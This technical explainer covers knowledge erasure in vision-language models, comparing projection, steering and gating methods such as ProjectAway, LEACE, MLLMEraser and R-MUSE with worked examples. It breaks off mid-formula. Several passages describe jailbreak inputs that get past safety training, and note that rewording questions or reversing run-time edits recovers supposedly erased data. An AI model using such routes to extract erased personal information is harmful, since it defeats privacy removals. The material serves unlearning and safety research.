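# Knowledge erasure in multimodal models: how it edits internal representations, what it removes, and how it compares with redistributing activation

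## Vision-language models, hidden states and what counts as erasure

Knowledge erasure is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained AI model, such as a person's face, an artist's style or a false rumour, while keeping the rest of what it learned. The wider field of machine unlearning has the same aim, usually stated as making the model behave as if it had never trained on certain examples. Both start from a finished model, because retraining a large model for every deletion request is rarely practical. But a neural network doesn't store each fact in a separate entry that an engineer could delete. Sarwar, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio*, that networks spread knowledge over shared representations, so removing one association can disturb unrelated behaviour.

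Knowledge erasure is more complicated in models that handle both images and text, because a photograph and a name can lead to the same fact by different routes. These models also allow another kind of intervention. *Beyond Dominant Patches* (Samin, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents Spatial Credit Redistribution, which shifts activation from dominant parts of an image to their neighbours without deleting anything. The paper mentions knowledge erasure as related work but doesn't explain how the two are related. Both act on the vectors a model computes as it processes an image and a question, so any comparison has to start with those vectors.

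### From image to image tokens

A vision-language model that writes text usually has three parts: a vision encoder, a projector that maps the encoder's output into the vector space of a language model, and the language model itself (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024, *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*). *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the sizes for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that researchers often use for such work. Its encoder is a CLIP model, which learned to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The projector, a two-layer network, then turns each patch's vector into a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same width as the language model's word vectors. These 576 vectors, called image tokens, enter the language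 model in one sequence with the text tokens and pass through 32 layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for that token at that layer.

*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that image tokens become more closely related to words as they pass through the language model. In a LLaVA-type model with a three-billion-parameter language model, the projector's output was not close to relevant words. At the input layer, the nearest words to most patches were unrelated strings, with cosine similarities of only about 0.1. At the output layer the words often fitted, for instance "tail" and "belly" for patches of a cat, although the language model had not been trained to label patches. When the researchers trained a version in which attention no longer updated the image tokens, its average on vision-centred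 benchmarks fell from 39.3 to 24.9. With a seven-billion-parameter language model the drop was smaller, from 45.0 to 40.8. Because an image token's meaning changes inside the language model, a direction that stands for a concept at one layer may not stand for it at another.

Information about an object is also localized among the image tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) replaced selected image tokens in LLaVA 1.5 with an average token and counted how many correct identifications turned wrong. When they replaced the tokens over an object and those directly next to them, 33 of the 576 on average, the model dropped the object from 72% of its descriptions. When asked whether the object was there, it changed its answer from "yes" to "no" in 51% of cases. Each image had a single small instance of the object and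 fewer than four annotated objects, so the result may not carry over to crowded scenes.

### What a layer does to a hidden state

Each layer adds to a hidden state and never overwrites it. Neo and colleagues write the update for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention part and $f$ that of the feed-forward part. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next word.

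Attention moves information between tokens. For a receiving token $i$ and every token $j$ at or before it, the layer computes a score from a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_j$, and turns the scores into weights:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Later tokens get a score of minus infinity and so a weight of zero. The weights for each receiving token sum to one, so if one patch gets more weight, the rest together get less. Later patches can draw on earlier ones, but not the reverse. Kim and colleagues consider this restriction unsuitable for images, which have no natural first or last patch.

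The feed-forward part works on each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed to read it as a memory, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it out in that form. Leaving out the constant terms,

$$f(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each unit $i$ has a key $k_i$ that matches some pattern in the input and a value $v_i$ that the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the match $m_i$ (the function $\phi$ is a fixed non-linearity). A typical layer has about four times as many units as the hidden state has dimensions. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients $m_i$ have no fixed total, so one can shrink without any other growing. The idea that each key stands for a recognisable pattern began as a conjecture, and viewing the layer as a memory is still an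 interpretation of the formula, though an influential one. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (2025) applies it to vision-language models and describes attention as mixing information across tokens and feed-forward layers as bringing in what the model learned in training.

Roughly, a vision-language model stores its general knowledge of the world in its weights and holds information about the current picture in the hidden states of the image tokens. Editing those hidden states can therefore hide an object in one picture without changing what the model knows about such objects in general.

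Normalisation completes the picture. In all four model families that Samin and colleagues tested (Chameleon, LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL2), each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

$$x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x)).$$

The normalisation in these models, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescales each entry by a learned factor. Multiplying a hidden state by ten therefore barely changes the next block's normalised input. The length still matters because the residual stream keeps it, and adding a block's output of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

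### Why anyone wants a model to forget

Privacy law is the most formal reason for erasing knowledge. *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. It also cites the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of the newspaper's articles in training. Sarwar and colleagues add harmful or sexual content, protected artistic styles, biased associations, and hidden triggers that an attacker has planted through poisoned data.

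False associations are a separate case because the model has learned something untrue. *OFFSIDE* (2025), a benchmark of 640 images of 80 Premier League footballers, tests whether models can forget transfer rumours, some of which appear in the images. Jiang and colleagues use "knowledge erasure" for removing an object that the model wrongly reports in one image. They subtract that object's direction from the image tokens, which doesn't require removing any stored fact about the world.

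How thorough erasure must be depends on its purpose. Ren and colleagues suggest that data protection law may require strong guarantees that the information has left the model, whereas a filter for harmful knowledge may only need to control the output. Controlling the output is enough only while the public can reach the model solely through prompts. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), another survey, methods that change only behaviour protect against outsiders who send ordinary queries. Anyone who can download a model's weights can inspect its internals or train it further, so removing hazardous knowledge from such a model also requires the stronger guarantees.

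### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained model

The usual formal account starts from the training data $D$. The forget set $D_f$ contains the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ is the rest. Training on all of $D$ gave the original model. Training from scratch on $D_r$ alone would give the reference model $M_r$, and an unlearning procedure should turn the original into a model $M_u$ that matches $M_r$ without the cost of that second training run. Since training involves chance, the comparison is between distributions. Sarwar and colleagues state it with two tolerances, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, borrowed from differential privacy. For every set of outcomes $R$, covering both parameters and outputs,

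$$\Pr(M_r \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(M_u \in R) + \delta,$$

and the same must hold with $M_r$ and $M_u$ exchanged. Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and suppose that the retrained model would put the right name to a certain face 20% of the time. The unlearned model then has to name it between about 17% and 23% of the time. With both tolerances at zero, the match has to be exact.

A model can forget too much. OFFSIDE gives an example, although its baseline is the model before any training on the football data, which only approximates a model retrained on the retain set. That untouched model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classified 49.4% of the forget-set items correctly, and fine-tuning on rumours and facts together raised the figure to 64.4%. One unlearning method, gradient difference, then lowered it to 23.5%, far below the baseline. On a separate factuality score, however, the same unlearned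 model still reached 6.56, against 3.67 for the untouched one, so by that measure it had forgotten too little.

Few methods come with a proof that they meet the criterion. Sarwar and colleagues describe most multimodal unlearning as heuristic, and say that in image generators it typically suppresses a concept without proving erasure. In practice, developers minimise the sum of two losses, one that penalises remaining knowledge of the forget set and one that penalises damage to the retain set, and then measure the result. The criterion also fits what the survey calls instance-level forgetting, which concerns particular examples, better than it fits concept-level forgetting. A single image and its caption make a clear forget set, but nobody can list all the examples from which a model learned a concept such as "violence", and it is hard to say what the retrained model would have been.

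Unlearning an image-text pair also requires deciding which part of the pair to remove. In *MultiDelete for Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Cheng and Amiri (2023) present what they call the first unlearning method for multimodal data, which aims to remove only the link between an image and its text. After unlearning, the model should treat the two as it would an image and a text drawn at random from different pairs, while its representation of each on its own stays the same. For a private person this seems the sensible target, because a model that never trained on someone's photographs would still encode their face in a new picture but would fail to attach a name to it.

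Knowledge editing replaces one fact with another, whereas unlearning only removes it. After unlearning a transfer rumour, a model should ideally have no information about the transfer, while an edited model should output the correct club. OFFSIDE tests the two steps in sequence, first unlearning the rumour and then fine-tuning on a corrected version. The terms are not used consistently, however. Ren and colleagues classify as "model editing" a method that removes knowledge by subtracting a learned difference from the weights, without adding a replacement fact.

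### Removal and suppression

A model that no longer gives an answer may have lost the information or may only have stopped expressing it. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion as the removal of a class's representations from every layer. In suppression, the representations remain in the intermediate layers but the output masks them. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) uses information theory to explain why suppression can look like deletion. The decoder, the part of the model that turns hidden states into text, can ignore a secret and so bring the information about it in the output close to zero. This doesn't change the information in the hidden states, which depends only on the layers that produce them and stays above zero.

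Nobody can check every layer for every possible trace, so any workable definition has to refer to a test. Removal here means that a stated test can no longer recover the information from the model's internals. Suppression means that the model's answer no longer shows the information but the test still recovers it. The test may be a probe, which is a small model trained to read hidden states, or a short round of relearning. A finding of removal is therefore provisional, because a stronger test may overturn it. Ren and colleagues use similar terms to classify methods by their designers' intent, as removal-intended or suppression-intended. They report growing evidence that removal-intended methods often only suppress.

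Recovery tests and the retraining standard can also give different results. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on ten classes, then, for comparison, retrained it from the pretrained checkpoint without the class "bird". The retrained model got no birds right. When the researchers restored the bird features in one intermediate layer, accuracy on birds rose to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. The model had never been fine-tuned on the forget set, yet it failed the test for deletion, most likely because it had already learned what birds look like in pretraining. Because the test copies feature values from the original model and amplifies them, a high score shows that the later layers can still use those features, but not how strongly the retrained model produces them unaided. The retraining standard concerns whether knowledge came from the forget set,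 while a recovery test checks whether the model has that knowledge at all. Meeting the retraining standard may be enough for a privacy request, but the source of the knowledge hardly matters if it is hazardous.

Removing one feature can also remove others. The small network in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) compresses many features into a shorter hidden vector, and two of them, A and B, end up pointing in opposite directions along one axis. A linear edit that removes B's axis therefore removes A too. Retraining only the output side can keep B out of the output, but it leaves the encoder unchanged, so it suppresses B rather than erasing it. The network is far simpler than a vision-language model, but large models also pack many features into limited space, so the same conflict between removing one feature completely and preserving others may arise there.

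### Four operations and a three-token example

Sarwar and colleagues sort unlearning methods by where they intervene: in the data, during training, in the network's architecture, through direct edits without training, or while the model generates its output. For a comparison with redistribution, it is more useful to sort them by what they do to the vectors. Four operations account for most methods.

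- Subtract a direction. The edit takes away the part of a hidden state that lies along the concept. In the survey's notation $h' = (I - UU^\top)h$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept. Applying the same factor to a weight matrix, $W' = W(I - UU^\top)$, makes the edit permanent.
- Add a direction. A fixed vector, the steering vector, pushes every hidden state the same way, whatever the state contained before.
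- Shrink a unit. The edit multiplies one coefficient $m_i$ in a feed-forward layer by a number below one, so that the unit writes less of its value $v_i$ into the residual stream.
- Move activation elsewhere. Some tokens lose activation and others gain it, with no concept singled out for deletion.

Training can produce similar shifts by changing the weights. An edit applied only while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can turn the edit off.

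Two quantities help track these operations. The first is the activation mass of a group of tokens, the sum of the lengths of their hidden states, $\sum_i \lVert h_i \rVert_2$. This is a descriptive term, not an established measure. Activation mass is a poor measure of content. In experiments by Neo and colleagues, about three image tokens per picture had unusually long hidden states, and replacing them changed only 5% of the descriptions and none of the yes-or-no answers. The second quantity is the summed concept component, $\sum_i h_i \cdot t$, where $t$ is a unit vector in the direction of the unwanted concept.

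Suppose an image has three tokens and each hidden state has two dimensions. The concept lies along $t = (1, 0)$, and the second dimension represents everything else in the image.

| Token | Hidden state | Length | Component along $t$ | Component ÷ length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7 | 4 | |

The activation mass is 7 and the summed concept component is 4. Dividing 4 by 7 does not give the concept's share of the mass, because perpendicular components combine by Pythagoras's theorem. The first token's components of 3 and 4 give a length of 5. The example also assumes that $t$ is known and that nothing else shares its direction, and these assumptions may not hold in a real model with thousands of dimensions.

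The first token holds three of the four units of the concept. But the next block receives normalised vectors, and normalisation (leaving aside its learned factors) reduces each token to its direction, so the last column is the relevant one for that block. In that column, the concept is stronger in the second token, which is a fifth as long as the first.

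## Projecting out or adding a direction while the model runs

The most direct way to hide an object from a vision-language model is to subtract the object's direction from the image tokens while the model processes the image. Jiang and colleagues based their knowledge erasure algorithm, ProjectAway, on this idea. Later methods subtract a direction linked to hallucination in general, or add one that pushes the model towards refusing to answer. Most of these edits don't change the weights, so whether they erase anything depends on what they do to the information in the hidden states.

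### Subtracting an object from the image tokens

ProjectAway first needs to know which objects the image tokens encode, and for this the researchers used a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally multiplies only its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to hidden states from earlier layers. The highest probability that an object's word reaches, at any patch $i$ and any layer $l$, is the model's "internal confidence" in that object:

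$$c_o = \max_{l,\,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{l})_o.$$

Jiang and colleagues studied the open models LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, both with seven billion parameters. Objects that the models invented tended to have lower internal confidence ($c_o$) than objects in the picture. Using $c_o$ to detect hallucinations gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 in InstructBLIP and 0.68 in LLaVA, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using the probability that the model assigned to the word as it wrote the caption gave only 0.55 in InstructBLIP and 0.47 in LLaVA.

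The second step finds a vector for the object. The researchers ran its name, for instance "hot dog", through the language model without a picture and took the hidden state of the last token at a chosen layer. Call this vector $t$. In the third step, the algorithm goes through the image tokens at one layer and edits each hidden state $k$ whose dot product with $t$ is positive:

$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert_2^2}\,t \quad \text{if } k \cdot t > 0, \qquad k' = k \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

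With $\alpha = 1$, this is an ordinary projection, which leaves no component along $t$. The settings that worked best used a larger $\alpha$, which subtracts more than the full component. For InstructBLIP, the researchers edited layer 1 with a text vector from layer 2 and $\alpha = 1.5$. For LLaVA, they edited layer 19 with a text vector from layer 21 and $\alpha = 3.5$.

Editing at layer 19 limits how much information about the object ProjectAway can remove. In earlier layers, the image tokens still contain that information, and attention can copy it into the question and caption tokens. ProjectAway doesn't edit those text tokens, so the information can still reach the answer.

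### How well ProjectAway removes objects

The main experiment used 5,000 random training images from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. The researchers had each model caption the images, erased the mentioned objects one at a time, and counted how often each one disappeared from the new caption. They also erased all hallucinated objects in an image together, and then all real ones, and measured the effect with CHAIR, which checks captions against the human annotations. CHAIR-I is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one such object.

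| | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects removed, one at a time | 83.3% | 86.0% |
| Real objects removed, one at a time | 16.2% | 6.9% |
| CHAIR-S without edits | 54.1 | 51.1 |
| CHAIR-S after erasing hallucinated objects | 33.2 | 35.5 |
| CHAIR-S after erasing real objects | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| CHAIR-I without edits | 15.0 | 14.6 |
| CHAIR-I after erasing hallucinated objects | 8.94 | 11.2 |
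| CHAIR-I after erasing real objects | 17.3 | 15.2 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that hallucinated objects are easier to remove than real ones because they leave a weaker trace in the image tokens. ProjectAway is therefore poor at erasing objects that are really in the image. In LLaVA, 93% of the real objects stayed in the caption even though the edit had more than cancelled their component along $t$. A larger $\alpha$ doesn't help, because at high values the captions lost real and hallucinated objects alike and turned into nonsense.

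The removal rates also make the edited captions look cleaner than they were. LLaVA's unedited captions contained 4,372 hallucinated objects. Erasing them together removed 72.8%, which should have left about 1,190, but the edited captions contained 3,348. About 2,160 were therefore new, assuming that both figures count objects in the same way. For InstructBLIP the total fell from 4,545 to 2,672, and the same calculation gives about 1,500 new ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the removed objects may give way to others in which the model is more confident, which would explain why the number of correctly detected objects rose slightly, by 8 in LLaVA and 11 in InstructBLIP. These net gains are tiny compared with the number of new hallucinations, so many of the objects in which the model was more confident were also absent from the picture.

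In this experiment, the researchers knew from the annotations which objects were hallucinated. A deployed system wouldn't have annotations, so they also tried selecting objects whose internal confidence fell below a threshold, 0.2 for InstructBLIP and 0.1 for LLaVA. Compared with ordinary beam search, this reduced hallucinated objects on 500 other images from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP and from 583 to 444 in LLaVA. Some real objects also fell below the threshold, but this did little harm because ProjectAway rarely removes real objects.

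### What happens to the three tokens

The example from the previous section shows what different values of $\alpha$ do. The tokens are $(3, 4)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the concept lies along $t = (1, 0)$. The third token has no component along $t$, so the edit does not change it.

| $\alpha$ | First token | Second token | Summed concept component | Activation mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (3, 4) | (1, 0) | 4 | 7 |
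| 1 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| 1.5 | (−1.5, 4) | (−0.5, 0) | −2 | 5.8 |
| 2 | (−3, 4) | (−1, 0) | −4 | 7 |
| 3.5 | (−7.5, 4) | (−2.5, 0) | −10 | 12 |

The edit multiplies each positive component by $1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the concept component, and the mass drops from 7 to 5. At $\alpha = 2$ each positive component changes sign and the mass stays at 7. At LLaVA's setting of $\alpha = 3.5$, the first token's component becomes $3 - 3.5 \times 3 = -7.5$ and the token's length becomes $\sqrt{7.5^2 + 4^2} = 8.5$. The three lengths then add up to $8.5 + 2.5 + 1 = 12$, so erasure at this setting leaves the tokens with more activation than they had before.

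The edit also leaves the information in place. A component of −7.5 is as easy to read as one of 3, and anyone who knows $\alpha$ can divide by −2.5 to recover the original. Recovery is less straightforward in a real model, because some tokens have a negative component from the start and the edit doesn't mark which ones it has changed. The reversal probably helps the edit work. If later layers use a positive component as evidence for the object, they may use a negative one as evidence against it. The model would then leave the object out of the caption because its hidden states point the other way, which is suppression in the previous section's terms.

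### What linear erasure theory guarantees

Even at $\alpha = 1$, removing the component along one vector need not remove the concept, because other directions may carry it as well. The theory of linear erasure gives an exact condition for when an edit has done enough. Let $x$ be a hidden state and let the label $z$ be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. A linear reader predicts $z$ from a score $w \cdot x + b$. The hidden states are *linearly guarded* if no choice of $w$ gives a lower average loss than $w = 0$, which means ignoring $x$ and giving the same prediction every time. This is the case exactly when the two groups have the same average hidden state:

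$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z = 1] = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z = 0].$$

Equal averages are enough when the loss is a convex function of the score, as squared error and logistic loss are. By Jensen's inequality, a reader's average loss within each group is at least the loss at that group's average score. If the groups have equal average hidden states, they also have equal average scores, so a reader that always outputs that average score does at least as well.

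LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces such states with a single formula. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two group averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. For one yes-or-no concept, and if $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the edit is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta.$$

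After LEACE edits the hidden states, their average is the same for every group. Of all the edits that achieve this by multiplying the hidden states by a matrix and adding a constant, LEACE's changes them least, measured by average squared distance.

The guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose that after an edit, the component along some direction is always 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal chance when it is present. The average is 0 in both cases, so no linear reader can do better than a constant, but a reader that squares the component gets every case right. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so the guarantee doesn't cover them either. It also holds only for a particular layer and distribution of examples.

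ProjectAway doesn't meet the linear condition either. Its vector comes from the object's name, not from labelled hidden states, so nothing forces the averages to match. Editing only tokens with positive dot products can also leave them different. For example, if tokens showing the object have a component of 2 along $t$ and other tokens have −1, an edit with $\alpha = 1$ moves the first group to 0 and leaves the second at −1, so a linear classifier can still tell them apart.

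### Projecting out hallucination in general

Two methods from 2026 drop the single object and look for a whole subspace linked to hallucination. Lin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HulluEdit*, edit the hidden state from which the model is about to predict its next word, at the last layer, and leave the image tokens as they are. They split this state $h$ into three perpendicular parts:

$$h = h_U + h_P + h_R.$$

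The first part, $h_U$, lies in a subspace of eight dimensions that summarises the image tokens at an earlier layer (layer 26 in LLaVA), with more weight on patches that resemble the current state. The second, $h_P$, lies in five further dimensions that summarise recent text tokens once the visual subspace has been taken out. Lin and colleagues treat it as the influence of language habits, such as expecting a fork beside a plate. Everything else goes into $h_R$. The edit keeps the visual part and shrinks the other two:

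$$h' = h_U + s_P\,h_P + s_R\,h_R, \qquad s_R = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_n}, \quad s_P = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda_n + \lambda_p}.$$

The strengths depend on each part's share of the squared length of $h$. With $v = \lVert h_U\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2$ and $c = \lVert h_P\rVert^2 / \lVert h\rVert^2$, they are $\lambda_n = \kappa(1 - v)/v$ and $\lambda_p = \lambda_0\,c/(1 - c)$, each capped at a maximum. A weak visual part (small $v$) or a strong text part (large $c$) makes the edit stronger. For example, if $\lambda_n = 1$ and $\lambda_p = 2$, a quarter of $h_P$ and half of $h_R$ remain. A gate skips the edit when the visual part is strong and the text part is weak.

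Since the shrinking factors never reach zero, HulluEdit doesn't delete anything. It changes the balance between the parts, and that balance survives when the model normalises the state before predicting a word. The mathematics guarantees that $h_U$ stays the same, but its eight dimensions cannot hold everything the model knows about a picture. On MME, a benchmark with separate scores for different visual skills, LLaVA's score for whether objects exist rose from 181.67 to 195.00 and its score for position from 104.44 to 126.67, while counting fell from 118.33 to 105.00. Lin and colleagues suspect that numerical detail sits in the part they shrink.

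In HulluEdit, the gate mattered more than separating the text subspace from the visual one. On LLaVA, the full method lowered CHAIR-S from 20.4 to 13.0. The score was 15.9 when the researchers built the text subspace without first removing the visual one, and 22.9 when they left out the gate, which is worse than with no edit.

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, apply a projection to the weights instead. Their method, MPD, starts from pairs of descriptions of the same image, one faithful and one with invented content. For each layer the averaged hidden states of these descriptions form two matrices, $X^+$ and $X^-$, with one row per example. MPD takes the part of the second that lies outside the space of the first:

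$$\tilde{X} = (I - P)\,X^-.$$

The idea is to separate invention from the general features of language that both descriptions share, which a plain difference $X^- - X^+$ would mix together. (The paper builds $P$ from the left singular vectors of $X^+$, and a matrix of that kind mixes examples. To project in the space of features, as the argument requires, $P$ would need the right singular vectors and would have to stand on the other side of $X^-$.) MPD then picks the weight vectors $w$ most similar to the rows of $\tilde{X}$ and removes their component in that space:

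$$w \leftarrow \left(I - \tilde{X}^\top(\tilde{X}\tilde{X}^\top)^{-1}\tilde{X}\right)w.$$

Both papers compare their method with Nullu, an earlier method that projects weights away from a hallucination subspace without selecting which weights to edit. The table gives the CHAIR-S score for each method.

| Model | No edit | Nullu | HulluEdit | MPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
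| MiniGPT-4 | 32.4 | 21.4 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 14.0 |

The unedited rates are far below the 51.1 in the ProjectAway experiment partly because these captions stop at 64 tokens, which gives the models fewer chances to make mistakes. HulluEdit and MPD are about equal on two of the three models, where they differ by less than the spread that Zhu and colleagues report for their own results. The gains are smaller on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. On the hardest set of questions, HulluEdit raised LLaVA's accuracy from 77.6% to 82.5%, and MPD raised it from 78.0% to 79.6%.

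MPD's edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs. Both methods weaken a model's tendency to invent things, which is useful, but neither makes it forget a particular person, object or fact, which is the usual goal of unlearning.

### Adding a direction towards refusal

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state, whereas projection subtracts one. The steering vector is usually the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of inputs that lead to opposite behaviour. This is hard to apply to unlearning because the natural comparison would be between a model that has forgotten the target and one that hasn't, and a developer who already had the first model wouldn't need steering.

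Ding, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMEraser*, get round this by using refusals. One group of inputs, $D^+$, pairs ordinary images with harmful requests that the model turns down. The other, $D^-$, pairs requests that get past the model's safety training with images altered to make it comply. The erasure direction is the difference in average hidden state at a given layer:

$$d = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+} h - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} h.$$

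These inputs don't have to mention the people or facts the model should forget. The vector $d$ represents refusing as opposed to complying, and adding it for every question would make the model refuse everything. So MLLMEraser needs a second component that applies $d$ only to questions about the forget set.

That component is a matrix fitted to hidden states from both sets. Ding and colleagues first compute a projection $P$ that sends every retain-set state to zero, and then fit a matrix $W$ by least squares so that $WPh$ comes close to $d$ for forget-set states. The edited state is $h' = h + \lambda WPh$. Because the target is the same vector $d$ for every forget-set example, the solution simplifies to

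$$h' = h + \lambda\,(u \cdot h)\,d,$$

where $u$ is a fixed vector, $u \cdot h$ is close to 1 for forget-set questions, and it is 0 for the retain-set questions used in the fit. The gate is therefore a linear detector. Take two dimensions again and suppose that all retain-set questions give states along $(0, 1)$ while a forget-set question gives $(3, 4)$. Then $u = (1/3, 0)$ works, since it scores the forget-set question 1 and the others 0. A reworded version of the question with state $(1.5, 4)$ would score 0.5 and receive only half the push. The construction also needs room. If the retain-set states already span every dimension, only the zero matrix sends them all to zero, and no exact gate exists.

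The researchers tested MLLMEraser on MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of invented personal profiles with photographs. The forget set here was 5% of the profiles. A test set contains the same profiles with reworded questions and transformed images, and a set of real celebrities checks for side effects. These are the classification accuracies for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including two versions with one component changed:

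| | Forget | Test | Retain | Celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 67.2% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| MLLMEraser | 19.2% | 38.4% | 65.9% | 78.3% |
| Direction from text alone | 48.4% | 65.6% | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| No gate | 15.2% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 4.1% |

The best of the five training-based methods in the comparison lowered forget-set accuracy only to 51.2%, and it also lowered retain-set accuracy to 50.3%. MLLMEraser is far more selective. Its selectivity comes from the gate. Without it, as the last row shows, accuracy collapses on every set, so the direction itself contains almost no information about whom to forget. The text-only row suggests that a direction built without images misses much of what makes a multimodal model answer.

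The method was less effective on the test set, where accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, compared with 48 on the forget set. LLaVA showed the same pattern, with drops of 15 and 31 points. A linear detector fitted to particular questions would behave this way, because rewording a question moves the hidden state and weakens the intervention, so someone who wants the hidden answer can keep rewording the question.

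A low score isn't the same as forgetting. A model that had never trained on the invented profiles would guess, and sometimes guess right, whereas a model that refuses questions about certain names reveals that those names were targeted. Ding and colleagues describe their goal as erasure at the level of the response, and present it as an advantage that a developer can undo the edit.

### Steering the reasoning as well as the answer

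Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may contain information that the answer omits. To measure this, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added written reasoning for each question to MLLMU-Bench. Their leakage score averages how often the reasoning contains the forgotten detail word for word and how often another model judges that the reasoning implies it. If the model should forget that someone lives in Japan, reasoning that places him in Tokyo counts as an implied leak.

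Seven earlier unlearning methods left most of the leakage in place. The score on the forget set fell from 78.5% to between 51.2% and 71.5% for LLaVA, and from 82.4% to between 66.2% and 76.8% for Qwen2.5-VL. R²MU, which comes from work on text-only reasoning models, had the lowest scores, but it often damaged the reasoning, to the point where a model repeated words such as "wait".

Li and colleagues' method, R-MUSE, computes the contrast between refusing and answering twice, once over the answer tokens and once over the reasoning tokens. It rescales the two results, adds them, and takes the main direction of the sum, $v$. Another contrast, between step-by-step solutions and short direct answers on the retain set, gives a subspace that the researchers want to protect because it supports general reasoning. R-MUSE removes the part of $v$ that lies in that subspace. It also skips the edit when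 a large enough share of the question's hidden state lies in the subspace.

R-MUSE turns the hidden state towards $v$ and keeps its length, instead of adding a vector of fixed size. The further the state is from typical refusals, the larger the turn. If $v = (0, 1)$ in the three-token example and R-MUSE turns each token all the way to $v$, the tokens become $(0, 5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The concept component falls from 4 to 0 while the activation mass stays at 7. A full turn removes everything in the token except its length, whereas a partial turn leaves some of the concept.

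R-MUSE reduced leakage to 38.5% in LLaVA and 48.2% in Qwen, by far the lowest figures in the comparison, with almost no loss of accuracy on the retain set. Li and colleagues conclude that their method can effectively remove sensitive information from the model's reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the Qwen result, because more than half of the model's original leakage remains on their own benchmark.

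The experiments that switched off parts of the method are more informative. When the researchers built the direction from answer tokens alone, Qwen's accuracy on the forget set fell from 60.7% to 46.0%, but leakage only fell from 82.4% to 76.0%. The model gave fewer right answers but kept writing the facts into its reasoning. Because the facts appear in the text, readers can see without a probe that an edit aimed at the answer has only suppressed the information in these models.

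### Why the knowledge stays in the weights

A run-time edit changes a hidden state after the model computes it. The layers before the edit keep the same weights and produce the same states for the same input. If those states contained a person's name, a probe at one of those layers would still find it.

At the edited layer itself, adding a vector destroys nothing. If a linear reader could recover a fact from $h$ with the score $w \cdot h + b$, it can recover the same fact from $h + \lambda d$, because

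$$w \cdot (h + \lambda d) + b = w \cdot h + (b + \lambda\,w \cdot d),$$

and the second term is a constant for which the reader can correct. MLLMEraser's gate makes the push depend on the input, but the result is still reversible:

$$h = h' - \frac{\lambda\,(u \cdot h')}{1 + \lambda\,u \cdot d}\,d,$$

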